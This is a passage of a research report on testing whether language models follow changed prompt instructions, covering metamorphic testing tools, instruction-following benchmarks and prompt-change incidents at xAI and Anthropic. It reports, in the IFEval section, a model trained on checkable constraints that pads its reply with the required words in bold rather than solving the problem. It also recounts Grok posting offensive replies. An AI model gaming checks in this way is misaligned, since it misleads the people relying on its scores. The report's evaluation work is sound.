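Product teams change their instructions frequently, often without a formal test. The practitioners interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) described making a small change to the prompt, then reading a handful of outputs to get a sense of its effect. One team's developers held sessions of an hour or two to try queries and read the logs. They also preferred to fix problems by changing the prompt. "If we could fix it with prompting, we did," one participant said.

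Two companies have described more systematic comparisons, both after something went wrong. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting offensive replies on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update had brought back old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it had traced the cause to three passages through ablations, which means it removed parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered.

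One of these passages described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", which is obviously connected to the fault. Another was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. A reader of that instruction would probably not have expected offensive replies, which is a reason to test an instruction's effect on more than the property it mentions. xAI did not publish how many replies it compared or how it scored them, so outsiders cannot judge how much each passage contributed.

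The other account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* from April 2026, concerns the company's programming assistant, Claude Code. It explains that a new model tended to write at length, so the company added a line to the system message that limited the word count of final replies and of the text between actions. Anthropic put the line into use on April 16, after several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality.

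After users complained about the assistant, Anthropic removed lines from the system message one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models tested, and the company withdrew the line on April 20. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to this system message and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines.

The comparison has the structure of a changed-instruction test, although Anthropic does not describe it as metamorphic testing. Anthropic published a result only for content preservation, which here means the quality of the code. It does not report how much shorter the replies became, so we cannot tell how well the line controlled length. It also does not report the size of the evaluation. A 3% drop in one evaluation out of many could be chance, though that is less likely because the drop appeared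 in two models.

Three months later, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reported a much larger change. The company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system message for its newer models, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. One of the old rules was to write no comments in code by default. The new rule is to match the surrounding code, including how many comments it has.

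The newer models may do what the deleted rules required without being told, which is how Anthropic explains this result. But the evaluations may also have missed some of what the rules controlled. For example, evaluations that check only whether the code works would not detect a change in the number of comments. To distinguish these explanations, a tester would have to measure the property named in each deleted rule, with and without the rule.

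### Side effects of a prompt change

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) describes a small experiment on the same problem in enough detail for others to repeat it. Commey tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, rather than a deployed product. Each model ran under five versions of a prompt on three tasks of 30 cases each: extracting data in a fixed format, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following simple instructions.

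Stricter instructions about the output format improved data extraction in both models. General rules had less predictable effects. When Commey appended them to the user's message, Qwen's acceptable document-based answers fell from 26 of 30 to 9.

A fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the new rules fixed all 4 of the original failures, they must have broken 21 of the 26 successes to leave only 9. McNemar's test gives a probability of about 0.1% for a split at least as uneven as 21 to 4 arising by chance. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests because the 30 cases are not fully independent. Commey produced them by expanding a smaller set of handwritten cases.

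Commey compares prompts with different instructions but uses the term "metamorphic testing" only for checks that paraphrased inputs produce consistent outputs. The experiment also scores each output separately and then compares only the totals, so gains and losses can cancel out.

*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps developers test the rules in a prompt. It uses a language model to extract the rules and generate inputs that might lead a model to break them. In one example, the model must return only the tag for a word's part of speech. GPT-3.5 often put "Output:" in front of the tag, and other models sometimes added an explanation. The tool checks each output against the rules, so its individual tests are not metamorphic.

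Sharma and colleagues suggest keeping the tests and rerunning them whenever the prompt changes. To test a changed instruction, a developer would have to separate the tests of unchanged rules, which should still pass, from tests of the replaced rule, which need new expectations. Rerunning the tests of unchanged rules covers part of content preservation. If the part-of-speech prompt now asks for the tag and a short explanation, a reply with the tag alone should fail, although it was correct before.

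### Deliberately faulty prompts

Two research projects from 2026 change instructions mainly to find out whether a set of tests is any good. Both adapt mutation testing to agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. In mutation testing, software engineers insert a small fault into a program and see whether the existing tests detect it.

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a procedure in which a second model rewrites an agent's prompt to produce a particular kind of faulty behaviour. A targeted test then checks that the agent's behaviour has really changed. If it hasn't, the second model can try again, up to five attempts in all by default. Only the altered prompts that pass this check count towards the mutation score:

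mutation score = altered prompts that the tests detect / altered prompts that change the behaviour.

Suppose the procedure starts with 20 kinds of fault and produces a working faulty prompt for 17 of them. If the agent's tests detect 14 of these 17, the score is about 82%. The 3 undetected faults show the developer where tests are missing.

In the project's experiments, 87% of the intended faults changed the agent's behaviour. The procedure discards the other 13%, which makes sense when the aim is to judge the tests. Someone interested in control would want to examine those cases, because the second model may have written a poor alteration or the agent may have ignored a clear new instruction.

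*AgentAssay* (2026) describes a procedure that replaces a word in an instruction with a synonym, reorders the instructions, inserts irrelevant text or removes an instruction at random. A well-designed agent should behave the same after a synonym replacement or reordering, but react when an instruction is removed. The procedure therefore combines invariance relations with a directional one, as a test of control requires.

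However, the expectation that removing an instruction will change the output is too strong as a general rule. It would wrongly fault a model that is polite by default for staying polite without the request.

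## What the large catalogues of metamorphic relations cover

Testers can draw on nearly 200 metamorphic relations that researchers have collected for language-processing software, but these collections are of little help in testing whether a model follows changed instructions. Most of the relations require the output to stay the same, and none of the collections has a category for changes to the requested format, viewpoint or content.

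### METAL

In 2024, Hyun, Guo and Babar presented METAL, a framework for testing language models. It has 13 relations, which they tried on three models and six tasks, including sentiment analysis, question answering and summarisation. According to Zheng and colleagues, METAL covers robustness, fairness, efficiency and non-determinism (how much the output varies between runs).

METAL builds its relations from templates. Under the equivalence template, the tester changes the input without altering its meaning and expects an equivalent output. Under the discrepancy template, the tester alters the meaning and expects a different output. For example, swapping a few letters in the council minutes should not affect the summary, but the summary should change if the tester edits the minutes to say that the council has brought the reopening forward instead of postponing it.

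Twelve of METAL's relations reappear in a larger catalogue by Cho and colleagues. Eleven of them require the outputs to be equivalent, and the other replaces words with their antonyms and requires the outputs to differ. Even that relation cannot reveal a model that ignores instructions, because the tester changes the material and not the request.

METAL's main measure combines the attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that make a model violate a relation, with a score for similarity of meaning. In a later study, Hyun and colleagues used search algorithms to find the most effective alterations. Visually altered characters and synonyms chosen to fit the context exposed failures in many tasks. But the original study did not check by hand how many of the reported violations were real.

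### The catalogue of 191 relations

Cho and colleagues searched for papers up to June 2024 that applied metamorphic testing to natural language. They found 1,024 papers, kept the 44 that stated their relations explicitly, and extracted 191 different relations for 24 tasks. The tasks do not include following instructions. The largest groups of relations are for sentiment analysis (32), question answering without a supporting text (25) and translation (24). Cho, Ruberto and Terragni have also put the collection online in *Metamorphic Relations Catalog For Testing NLP Systems*, where other researchers can propose additions.

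About 20 of the 191 relations require only a "difference" between the outputs. Around ten more specify the kind of difference, such as a more positive sentiment or the opposite answer. Most of the rest require equivalent outputs.

A few relations require part of the output to change and the rest to stay the same. They apply to programs that list the names of people, places and companies in a text. If the tester removes a sentence, the new list should equal the old one minus the names from that sentence. This relation catches programs that still list the removed names and programs that lose other names because of the deletion. A changed-instruction test has the same structure, except that the tester would delete part of the request instead of part of the text.

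The catalogue also has five relations for dialogue systems that are given a persona, a short description of the character to play. The tester rewords the persona, or adds typing errors to the persona or the user's message, and the reply should stay equivalent. None of the five changes to a different persona and requires a different reply, although that would be a simple test of control over viewpoint.

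### Why the prompt stays fixed

Cho and colleagues keep the prompt fixed partly so that outputs can be compared. They also want relations that apply to any language software, including programs that take no instructions. They associate changes to the prompt with adversarial attacks, in which someone looks for wording that makes a particular model misbehave. That wording may not work on another model.

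These reasons make sense for a general catalogue, but they don't rule out tests of control. Two outputs can still be compared after the instruction changes if the relation specifies what should change and what should stay the same. Asking for a table instead of a paragraph is also not an attack, and a tester can send that request to any model that takes instructions.

The line between text and prompt is not always clear. In question answering, Cho and colleagues treat the user's question as part of the text, and the prompt only tells the model to answer it. Two relations in the catalogue combine two questions and the passages that contain their answers. One requires the output to answer both questions, and the other requires it to answer the first.

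With the minutes, the source inputs could be "When will the library reopen?" and "Why did the council delay the reopening?", and the follow-up input would ask both. The relation that requires both answers effectively tests an inclusion constraint, because a model that ignores the added question fails. The relation that requires only the first answer is weaker, because that model would pass. It shows only that the added question did not disturb the original answer. A tester could use both relations together, the first to check compliance and the second to check that the original content is preserved. Cho and colleagues included neither relation in their experiments, so they report no failure rates for them.

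Another relation in the catalogue adds a security instruction to a multiple-choice question and requires the answer to stay the same. Although this relation changes the instructions, it is an invariance test. It can show that the added instruction did not harm the answer, but not that the model followed it.

### Results for 36 relations

For their experiments, Cho and colleagues built a tool called LLMORPH with 36 of the relations. They took 1,000 examples for each of four tasks: question answering with a supporting text, sentiment analysis, relation extraction (naming the relationship between two people or things in a text) and natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). They ran 561,267 tests in total on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. *LLMorph* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) presents the tool separately for researchers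 and developers who want to test models on unlabelled text.

On average, 18% of the tests reported a violation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes. It varied more by task, from 12% for question answering to 32% for relation extraction. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

Seven of the 36 relations require the output to change:

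| Change to the text | Required output | Tasks | Reported violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace words with antonyms | Different | All four | 27% |
| Remove keywords | Different | All four | 39% |
| Add a negation | Different | All four | 27% |
| Swap two entities whose relationship is not symmetrical | Opposite relationship | Relation extraction | 80% |
| Replace full stops with exclamation marks | Stronger sentiment | Sentiment analysis | 13% |
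| Add emphasising adverbs | Stronger sentiment | Sentiment analysis | 14% |
| Put nouns and adjectives in capitals | Stronger sentiment | Sentiment analysis | 21% |

These seven have an average violation rate of 32%, compared with 15% for the other 29. Without the swapped entities, the average is still 24%. The models may be worse at reacting to a change than at ignoring an irrelevant one, but some of the relations are also too strict. For example, the statement "The council met on Monday" neither supports nor contradicts "The council discussed the library" or "The council did not discuss the library", so a model that correctly gives the same verdict both times violates the negation relation.

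The way free-text outputs are compared adds to the problem. The similarity thresholds are 0.8 for equivalence and 0.4 for difference, so a pair that scores 0.6 fails whether the relation requires equivalence or difference. A test of control can avoid this by checking the property that should change, such as whether the reply is a table, instead of requiring the whole reply to be dissimilar.

#### Comparison with labelled answers

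The four datasets have answer keys, so Cho and colleagues could compare the metamorphic results with the correctness of each source output:

| | Source output correct | Source output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The metamorphic tests found a violation for only about 10 of every 37 wrong source outputs. In the other cases, the model was usually wrong in a consistent way. In another 11% of all tests, the source output was right but the relation was violated. Checking only the source outputs against an answer key would have missed these violations. Many of them point to an error in the follow-up output, but some are false alarms.

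#### Causes of false alarms

The paper gives slightly different figures for its manual check of violations. The introduction reports 937 violations, about 60% of them real, and the results section reports 967, 62% of them real. The second count fits the procedure better, because Cho and colleagues drew three violations for each of 108 combinations of task and relation on each of three models, which would total 972 if every combination had enough violations.

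The sample contained equal numbers of each kind of violation, so rare kinds count as much as common ones in the 62%, and the true share among all reported violations could be higher or lower. Earlier studies of language software report false-alarm rates from 0% to 57%, so a rate of about 40% is high but not unusual.

The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty follow-up input. In one example, a program meant to introduce a misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise. Other alterations were too small to justify the expected difference in output. Comparing outputs caused further false alarms. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the similarity score failed to match two ways of saying that the answer was unknown. In relation extraction, 24% occurred because several answers were correct, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles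 II's relationship to Charles I.

Repeating the tests did not separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran the tests behind 99,099 reported violations nine more times, and 28% failed all ten times. In the manually checked sample, 21% of real faults and 23% of false alarms failed every time. Among false alarms caused by faulty inputs, the share was 46%, because the same bad input went to the model in every run. False alarms caused by output comparison seldom failed every time, because a new reply often happened to pass.

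Changed-instruction tests should have fewer faulty inputs, because a tester can write one new instruction by hand and use it with every document, whereas LLMORPH alters every text automatically. The tester still has to make sure that the instruction suits every document, since "Mention the cost" is a poor test on a proposal that gives no price. Comparing the outputs is still difficult.

Cho and colleagues also suggest running LLMORPH whenever developers change a prompt and checking whether the failure rate rises. A rise could indicate that the new prompt has made the system less consistent. The tests would not show whether the new prompt had its intended effect, because each test uses the same prompt for both of its inputs.

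### METAMON

One tool does reverse a statement inside the prompt and expect the answer to reverse. Lee, An and Yoo (2025), in *METAMON*, use this method to find programs that behave differently from what their documentation describes. It works as follows:

1. A test generator runs part of a program and records the result as an assertion, such as "the output equals X".
2. GPT-3.5 receives the documentation and the assertion and has to label the assertion correct, incorrect or undecidable.
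3. METAMON reverses the assertion to "the output does not equal X" and asks again. If the documentation settles the matter, the label should reverse too.
4. The model answers each version five times, and METAMON combines the ten labels into a score.

In one example, a program should extract "line" from "line.separator", but a bug makes it return "ine". The assertion that the output equals "ine" contradicts the documentation, so the model should label it incorrect and label the reversed assertion correct.

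For the original assertion, each "correct" counts as +1, each "incorrect" as −1 and each "undecidable" as 0. For the reversed assertion, the signs are the other way round. If A is the total for the five original answers and B the total for the five reversed ones, the score is

s = (A + B) / 10.

A score of −1 means all ten answers indicate a contradiction with the documentation, and +1 means all ten indicate agreement. If the model ignores the reversal and answers "correct" ten times, A is 5 and B is −5, so the score is 0. METAMON therefore treats answers that don't change with the reversal as uninformative.

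Lee, An and Yoo tested METAMON on 9,482 pairs of documentation and assertion. Half of the assertions were wrong because the researchers had inserted errors into the programs. When METAMON reported every pair with a score of −0.1 or lower, 72% of its reports were right, and it found 48% of the wrong assertions. With a stricter limit of −0.4, 93% of its reports were right, but it found only 20% of the wrong assertions.

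When the score was computed from the original assertions alone, negative scores were no better than chance at identifying errors. The reversed assertions alone ranked the pairs almost as well as the full method did. The rank correlation between the score and the share of wrong assertions was −0.99 for both the reversed assertions and the full method, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering, but only −0.36 for the original assertions. The improvement may therefore come mainly from the wording of the reversed question rather than from comparing the two answers.

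Most pairs scored exactly 0, either because the model answered "undecidable" every time or because its answers cancelled out. Lee, An and Yoo do not report these cases separately, so it is unclear how often GPT-3.5 gave the same label to an assertion and its opposite. That figure would show whether the model reacted to the change.

METAMON is explicitly metamorphic, and its relation is directional. But both prompts give the model the same task, which is to judge an assertion against the documentation. The prompts differ in the material to be judged, and the purpose is to make the judgement more reliable. A changed-instruction test would keep the assertion and change the request, for example from a one-word label to a full explanation.

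### The 2026 survey

Zheng and colleagues provide the broadest overview of the field, a review of 93 studies published up to April 2026 that combine metamorphic testing with language models. In 70 of them, researchers tested language models or systems built on them, and in the rest they used language models to help test something else. The survey groups applications into five areas (factual errors, fairness, robustness, code, and dialogue and agents), none of which is control by instruction.

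Testers often change the prompt, but usually to check that the output stays the same. For instance, in *Effectiveness of symmetric metamorphic relations on validating the stability of code generation*, Chan, Keung and Yang (2025) tested ten models with seven relations of this kind. They changed the capitalisation of a programming request, repeated the request or paraphrased it, and expected code that did the same thing. PromptOps, another tool in the survey, makes nine kinds of small change. In some settings, more than 30% of models' yes-or-no answers changed when they should not have.

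Even a relation that mentions tone may be of this kind. MTF, a framework for testing web services, can change the tone of a user's message and check that the reply keeps a similar meaning. That tests whether the system works for users who write in different tones. To test control over the reply's tone, the user would have to ask for a formal reply and then a friendly one.

The survey also includes tests in which the model's output should change. In one study, researchers changed what a piece of code does and checked whether the model updated its summary. In another, they changed numbers or logical operators in code and checked whether the model's interpretation changed accordingly. Both studies changed the material but not the request. MORTAR, a method for testing dialogue systems, changes the earlier conversation. Some tests of models that translate questions into database queries come closer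 to checking whether a model follows changed instructions, because they change what the user asks for and predict how the results should change.

The survey describes no test in which a model must give the same content in a different format or from a different viewpoint. It does not count how many of the 70 studies contain a directional relation, so it gives no percentage for such tests. Its search required a term such as "metamorphic testing" in the title, abstract or keywords, so it could have missed studies that compare changed instructions under another name, as Farajidizaji and Raina do with their paired questions. The evidence supports only the conclusion that researchers who call their work metamorphic testing have seldom tested whether models follow changed instructions.

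Zheng and colleagues mention changed instructions once, among the open problems. They say that when several agents cooperate, a small change to one agent's instructions could affect the others. They also call for public collections of validated relations and a shared classification.

### A classification that testers could use

The closest thing to a list of controllable properties comes from research on user interfaces. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) separates the task in a prompt from the constraints on how the model should carry it out. In a request for "a friendly Slack announcement to team members", the task is to write the announcement, and the constraints are the friendly tone, intended readers and Slack format.

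The classification has five groups:

| Group | What the user specifies | Closest kind of constraint in this report |
|---|---|---|
| Format and structure | How the output is organised | Format |
| Length and conciseness | How long or detailed it is | Format |
| Audience and persona | Who will read it, or whose character the model takes | Viewpoint, for the persona |
| Content | What to include or leave out | Inclusion |
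| Tone and style | How it sounds | None |

The groups reflect preferences that users commonly express and are not meant to be exhaustive. Grammatical person and stance, for example, have no group of their own.

A tester could draw pairs of instructions from each group. Release is easy to check when a property's options exclude one another, as HTML, Markdown (a simple notation for headings and lists) and plain text do. The classification does not cover what should happen to the rest of the reply when a user switches between options, so the tester has to write that part of the relation.

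## Changing the required format

Format is the easiest of the three kinds of constraint to check, because a short program can often test whether a reply meets it. For example, a standard parser can check that a reply is valid JSON, and a word count can check that it meets a length limit.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known benchmark built on such checks. Each of its about 500 prompts contains one or more instructions that code can verify, such as "write in more than 400 words", drawn from 25 types.

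*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) explains that IFEval has four scores. The instruction-level score is the share of individual instructions that the model meets, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts in which it meets all of them. A reply that meets two of three instructions earns partial credit on the first score and none on the second. Each score has a strict version and a loose version, which also accepts a reply that passes after the checking program removes its first or last line or certain font markings. A reply that begins "Here is the JSON you asked for:" can therefore pass the loose check but not the strict one. The tester needs the strict check if other software will read the reply directly.

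Programs are also better than language-model judges at checking format. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Format Control for Large Language Model Generations*, compared the two on 200 samples, using human verdicts as the standard. Their Python functions were right every time and took half a second in total. GPT-4o was right 70% of the time, took over three minutes and cost $2.38. When asked about each reply 50 times, it also gave inconsistent verdicts on about a quarter of them, even with randomness set low.

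But a parser also accepts JSON that gives the wrong month, and a program that checks for a table also accepts one that omits the reason for the delay. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, give an extreme example from a model they had trained to meet such constraints. The prompt contained a maths problem about the price of flowers and required at least 972 words, some highlighted text and several unrelated words, such as "shoulder" and "interview". The model repeated the required words in bold, over and over, instead of solving the problem. A program that checks only the constraints could give this reply full marks.

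### Swapping one format for another

A tester can make the content easier to compare by naming the same fields in both instructions. With the council minutes, the two inputs could be:

- source input: "Summarise the minutes as JSON with the fields decision, old month, new month and reason. Output nothing else."
- follow-up input: "Summarise the minutes as a table with the rows decision, old month, new month and reason. Output nothing else."

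Suppose the model fills in the fields like this:

| Field | JSON reply | Table reply |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Postpone the library's reopening | Postpone the library's reopening |
| Old month | May | May |
| New month | September | September |
| Reason | Asbestos in the roof | More work needed |

The tester first confirms that the source output is valid JSON and then checks the three conditions:

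- Compliance: a program finds a table with the four required rows, so the reply passes.
- Release: the program finds no JSON in the follow-up output, so the reply passes.
- Content preservation: the months match, but the table no longer mentions asbestos, so the reply fails.

A program can compare the months, but a person or a language model has to judge whether the reasons match, because "asbestos in the roof" and "the surveyor found asbestos" agree in different words. The tester should also run the swap in the other direction, since a model may be better at producing one format than the other.

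### Changing a number

Some format constraints contain a number, which allows a relation between lengths. Suppose the tester asks for a summary of at most six sentences and then for one of at most three. If s(k) is the number of sentences in the reply when the limit is k, the relation is

if k′ < k, then s(k′) ≤ s(k).

Lowering the sentence limit must not produce a longer text. The relation allows equal lengths because a two-sentence summary satisfies both limits. But this means a model that always writes two sentences also passes. The tester can prevent this by setting the second limit below the length of the first reply. If the first reply has five sentences, a new limit of four or fewer requires a shorter reply.

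A model can meet a lower sentence limit by joining sentences with semicolons, without using fewer words. If users set the limit because they want less to read, the tester should also compare word counts.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, varied the word limit in 48 IFEval prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of 10, each time with "at least", "at most" and "around". They ran the resulting 10,944 prompts on the small model Qwen3-8B. Success varied sharply between neighbouring numbers, especially with "around". Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, even though any reply that met the old limit would also meet the new one.

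The length relation would miss these failures. A 590-word reply under a 600-word limit and a 640-word reply under a 610-word limit satisfy the relation, even though the second reply exceeds its limit. The tester therefore still needs to check each reply against its own limit.

A model may also follow an instruction for some numbers but not others. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on one range of numbers and tested it on another, it scored lower than when the training range included the tested numbers. In one of their constraints, the sentence limit was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. A tester should therefore try several numbers, including unusual ones.

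Instructions can also use numbers to specify style. Olar (2025), in *LLM Output Compliance with Handcrafted Linguistic Features*, asked five models from 2024 to reword a passage from the novel *Tristram Shandy* ten times, and then ten more times with numerical targets. The targets were the averages of ten features in CNN news articles. All five models moved closer to the target word count. Three moved closer to the target score on a reading-difficulty formula, and two moved further away. When the targets came from Yelp reviews and the passage was a sonnet by Oscar Wilde, adding the targets mostly made the match worse.

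The comparison has a directional relation, since the numbers should bring the text closer to the target, although Olar does not call this metamorphic testing. But all ten targets were in the same prompt, so the word-count result does not show how well a model responds to a word count alone.

### One JSON contract in four wordings

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) kept the required format fixed and reworded the instructions. This is an invariance test, although they don't describe it as metamorphic. Its main value for tests of control is that it scores format and content separately.

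The models had to sort short news texts into four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They had to reply with a JSON object and nothing else. The object had to contain exactly three fields:

- the category label;
- a passage of 5 to 10 words copied from the text to support the label;
- a list of three different phrases from the text, each 1 to 4 words long.

Maiti and Chowdhury wrote one original prompt and three paraphrases. They ran each prompt three times on each of 4,000 texts with eight open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, for a total of 384,000 replies. A program checked whether it could extract JSON from each reply and whether the three fields met the requirements. It also looked for the label, even in replies with broken JSON, so that a format error would not count as a change of category.

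The table gives the lowest and highest rates for each model. The first two columns of figures cover all four prompts, and the last compares each paraphrase with the original prompt.

| Model | Reply contains readable JSON | Fields meet the contract | Same label as under the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15–96% | 9–51% | 83–94% |
| Mistral 7B | 96–98% | 41–44% | 91–93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31–99% | 1–58% | 94–95% |
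| Falcon3 7B | 95–98% | 35–47% | 95–96% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 98–99% | 40–47% | 90–96% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 14–89% | 1–16% | 20–35% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 85–98% | 12–35% | 91–95% |
| LFM2 8B | 96–98% | 9–26% | 93–94% |

Qwen's results show most clearly why the two scores need to be separate. Under the first paraphrase, Qwen gave the same label as before in 94% of cases, but the share of its replies that met the contract fell from 50% to under 1%. A tester who compared only the labels would have missed this drop.

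Random variation does not explain this. When Maiti and Chowdhury ran the original prompt three times, Qwen produced readable JSON in all three runs for 98% of the texts. Olmo's three runs of the original prompt, however, gave the same label for only 34% of the texts, so its low agreement under the paraphrases may not come from the rewording.

Qwen may have failed because the first and third paraphrases leave out the word "list", which the original prompt and the second paraphrase use for the three phrases. Qwen produced readable JSON in about 98% of replies when the prompt included the word and in 31% when it didn't. In the example that Maiti and Chowdhury print, Qwen wrote the three phrases one after another without the square brackets that mark a list in JSON. This is still an error, because the result is not valid JSON, but the word "list" might have helped the model avoid it. A tester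 could check this by adding the word to the two paraphrases and running them again. The missing word cannot explain all the failures, since Llama 3 did badly under the first and second paraphrases and well under the third.

The contract check was also more lenient than the prompt. Under every wording, each model returned only JSON in at most about 15% of its replies. Falcon never returned only JSON, but up to 47% of its replies passed the check. Software that accepts only JSON would have rejected all of them. Maiti and Chowdhury also limited replies to 150 tokens (words or parts of words), so a model that began with an explanation could have reached the limit before completing the JSON.

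One of the study's measures, "execution agreement", is hard to interpret. Its definition includes only pairs in which both replies meet the contract, but it is about 70% for Mistral, and only 41% to 44% of Mistral's replies met the contract. It must therefore include other pairs too. The separate rates in the table are safer to use.

To turn this into a changed-instruction test, the tester would keep one wording and change the required format, for example from three phrases to two. The label should stay the same, and the number of phrases should change. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call their study metamorphic testing, but they changed the format of the user's uploaded document and expected the decision to stay the same. The decision differed between formats in 41% of cases. This shows a lack of robustness to input format, not a failure to follow a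 new format instruction.

### Constraint templates

Wang and colleagues created a benchmark from which a tester could generate many format changes automatically. Their dataset, VFF, has about 60 constraint templates. Each template has a blank, a set of values for the blank and a Python function that checks the result. For example:

| Template | Possible values |
|---|---|
| "Answer within … words." | 20, 30, 50 |
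| "Respond in … language." | English, Spanish |
| "Include the keyword …" | sky, river |

They started with 16 templates, used GPT-4 to suggest more, and checked the results by hand. "Format" is broad here, since about a third of the templates restrict the content of the reply and only 7.5% require a structure such as JSON.

Each test prompt combines a question with one, two or three constraints, which Wang and colleagues call levels 1 to 3. The reply passes only if it meets all of them. Each level has 7,000 test prompts, and these are some of the pass rates:

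| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.3% | 53.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.6% | 40.0% | 23.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.9% | 34.1% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.4% | 31.9% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.2% | 22.8% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3 8B after training on VFF | 85.6% | 59.7% | 38.4% |

These models are from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the decline from level to level is still informative. If GPT-4 Turbo met each constraint independently 76.3% of the time, it would meet three together in

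0.763³ ≈ 44%

of cases. The actual figure is 35.3%, so the constraints seem to make one another harder to meet. Some of them also conflict, because the dataset combines questions and constraints at random. Human reviewers of a sample rated how reasonable the prompts were on a five-point scale, and the average fell from 4.3 at level 1 to 3.3 at level 3.

The model in the last row was trained on its own replies. The Python functions checked which replies met the constraints, and training made such replies more likely. The trained model did better than GPT-4 Turbo on VFF at all three levels. But its strict prompt-level score on IFEval rose only from 68.2% to 68.5%, and its score on a benchmark of general instruction following fell from 83.1% to 78.1%. It seems to have learned to meet VFF's own constraints more than to follow format instructions in general.

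VFF does not compare replies to related prompts, so it is not a metamorphic test. A tester could turn it into one by changing the value in a template, because the same function can check the new value. The two values should be incompatible, as in "Respond in English" and "Respond in Spanish". The tester would also have to check that the two answers agree, because VFF's functions do not check whether an answer is correct.

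### IFBench

By 2025, many models had learned IFEval's types of instruction so well that the benchmark no longer distinguished them clearly. Pyatkin and colleagues note that models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. They built IFBench to test whether models could also follow unfamiliar constraints. It has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints that a program can check, such as requiring a response to contain two statements for every question or to end every sentence with an emoji. A second version of the benchmark gives the constraint in a later message.

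Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's small set of constraints. IFBench's new constraints are probably also harder in themselves, so overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

They then trained an earlier version of Tülu 3 by rewarding it for meeting constraints, and this reduced the general quality of its replies. AlpacaEval 2 measures that quality:

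| Version of the model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for meeting constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded for meeting constraints and for general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

A tester who checked only compliance would choose the model in the second row, even though its quality dropped. The model in the third row kept most of the original quality but gained much less on IFBench.

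Checking quality does not always make a model worse at following format instructions. *VerIF* (2025) describes training a model with both programs and a language-model judge to check its responses. The model scored 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 74.7% when trained without the judge.

Other successors extend IFEval to new settings. M-IFEval has rules specific to French, Japanese and Spanish. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) presents instructions that go against habits models learn in training, and *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) combines images with instructions in Chinese and English. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still reports results on the older IFEval and IFBench.

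### Altered IFEval prompts

A high score on IFEval does not guarantee that a model will succeed when a user words the request differently. Dong and colleagues tested this with IFEval++, which adds nine related prompts to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. They illustrate the three kinds of alteration with a request for a blog post about sleep:

| Alteration | Original | Altered prompt | Requirement checked |
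|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "at least 400 words" | "the post should be at least 400 words long" | At least 400 words |
| Added constraint | "at least 400 words" | The same, plus an instruction to use plain text with a blank line between paragraphs | At least 400 words |
| Changed requirement | "at least 400 words" | "around 450 words" | Around 450 words |

There are three prompts of each kind, all written by a language model. GPT-5-mini received each prompt along with the scoring program's code and screened out faulty prompts. In a trial, it caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts. This screening addresses the problem that caused many of the false alarms in the study by Cho and colleagues, where automatic changes often produced unsuitable inputs.

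The main measure, reliable@10, is the share of cases in which the model passes the original prompt and all nine related ones. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. These are the results for GPT-5, the most reliable, and Llama 3.3 70B, the most reliable open model:

| Prompts that the model must all pass | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9% | 92.1% |
| Original and three rewordings | 90.4% | 88.9% |
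| Original and three with an added constraint | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| Original and three with a changed requirement | 88.7% | 80.6% |
| All ten | 78.4% | 71.0% |

Weaker models lost more. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. The rankings also changed. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original prompts but 7th on reliable@10. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores do not show how reliable the newest models are.

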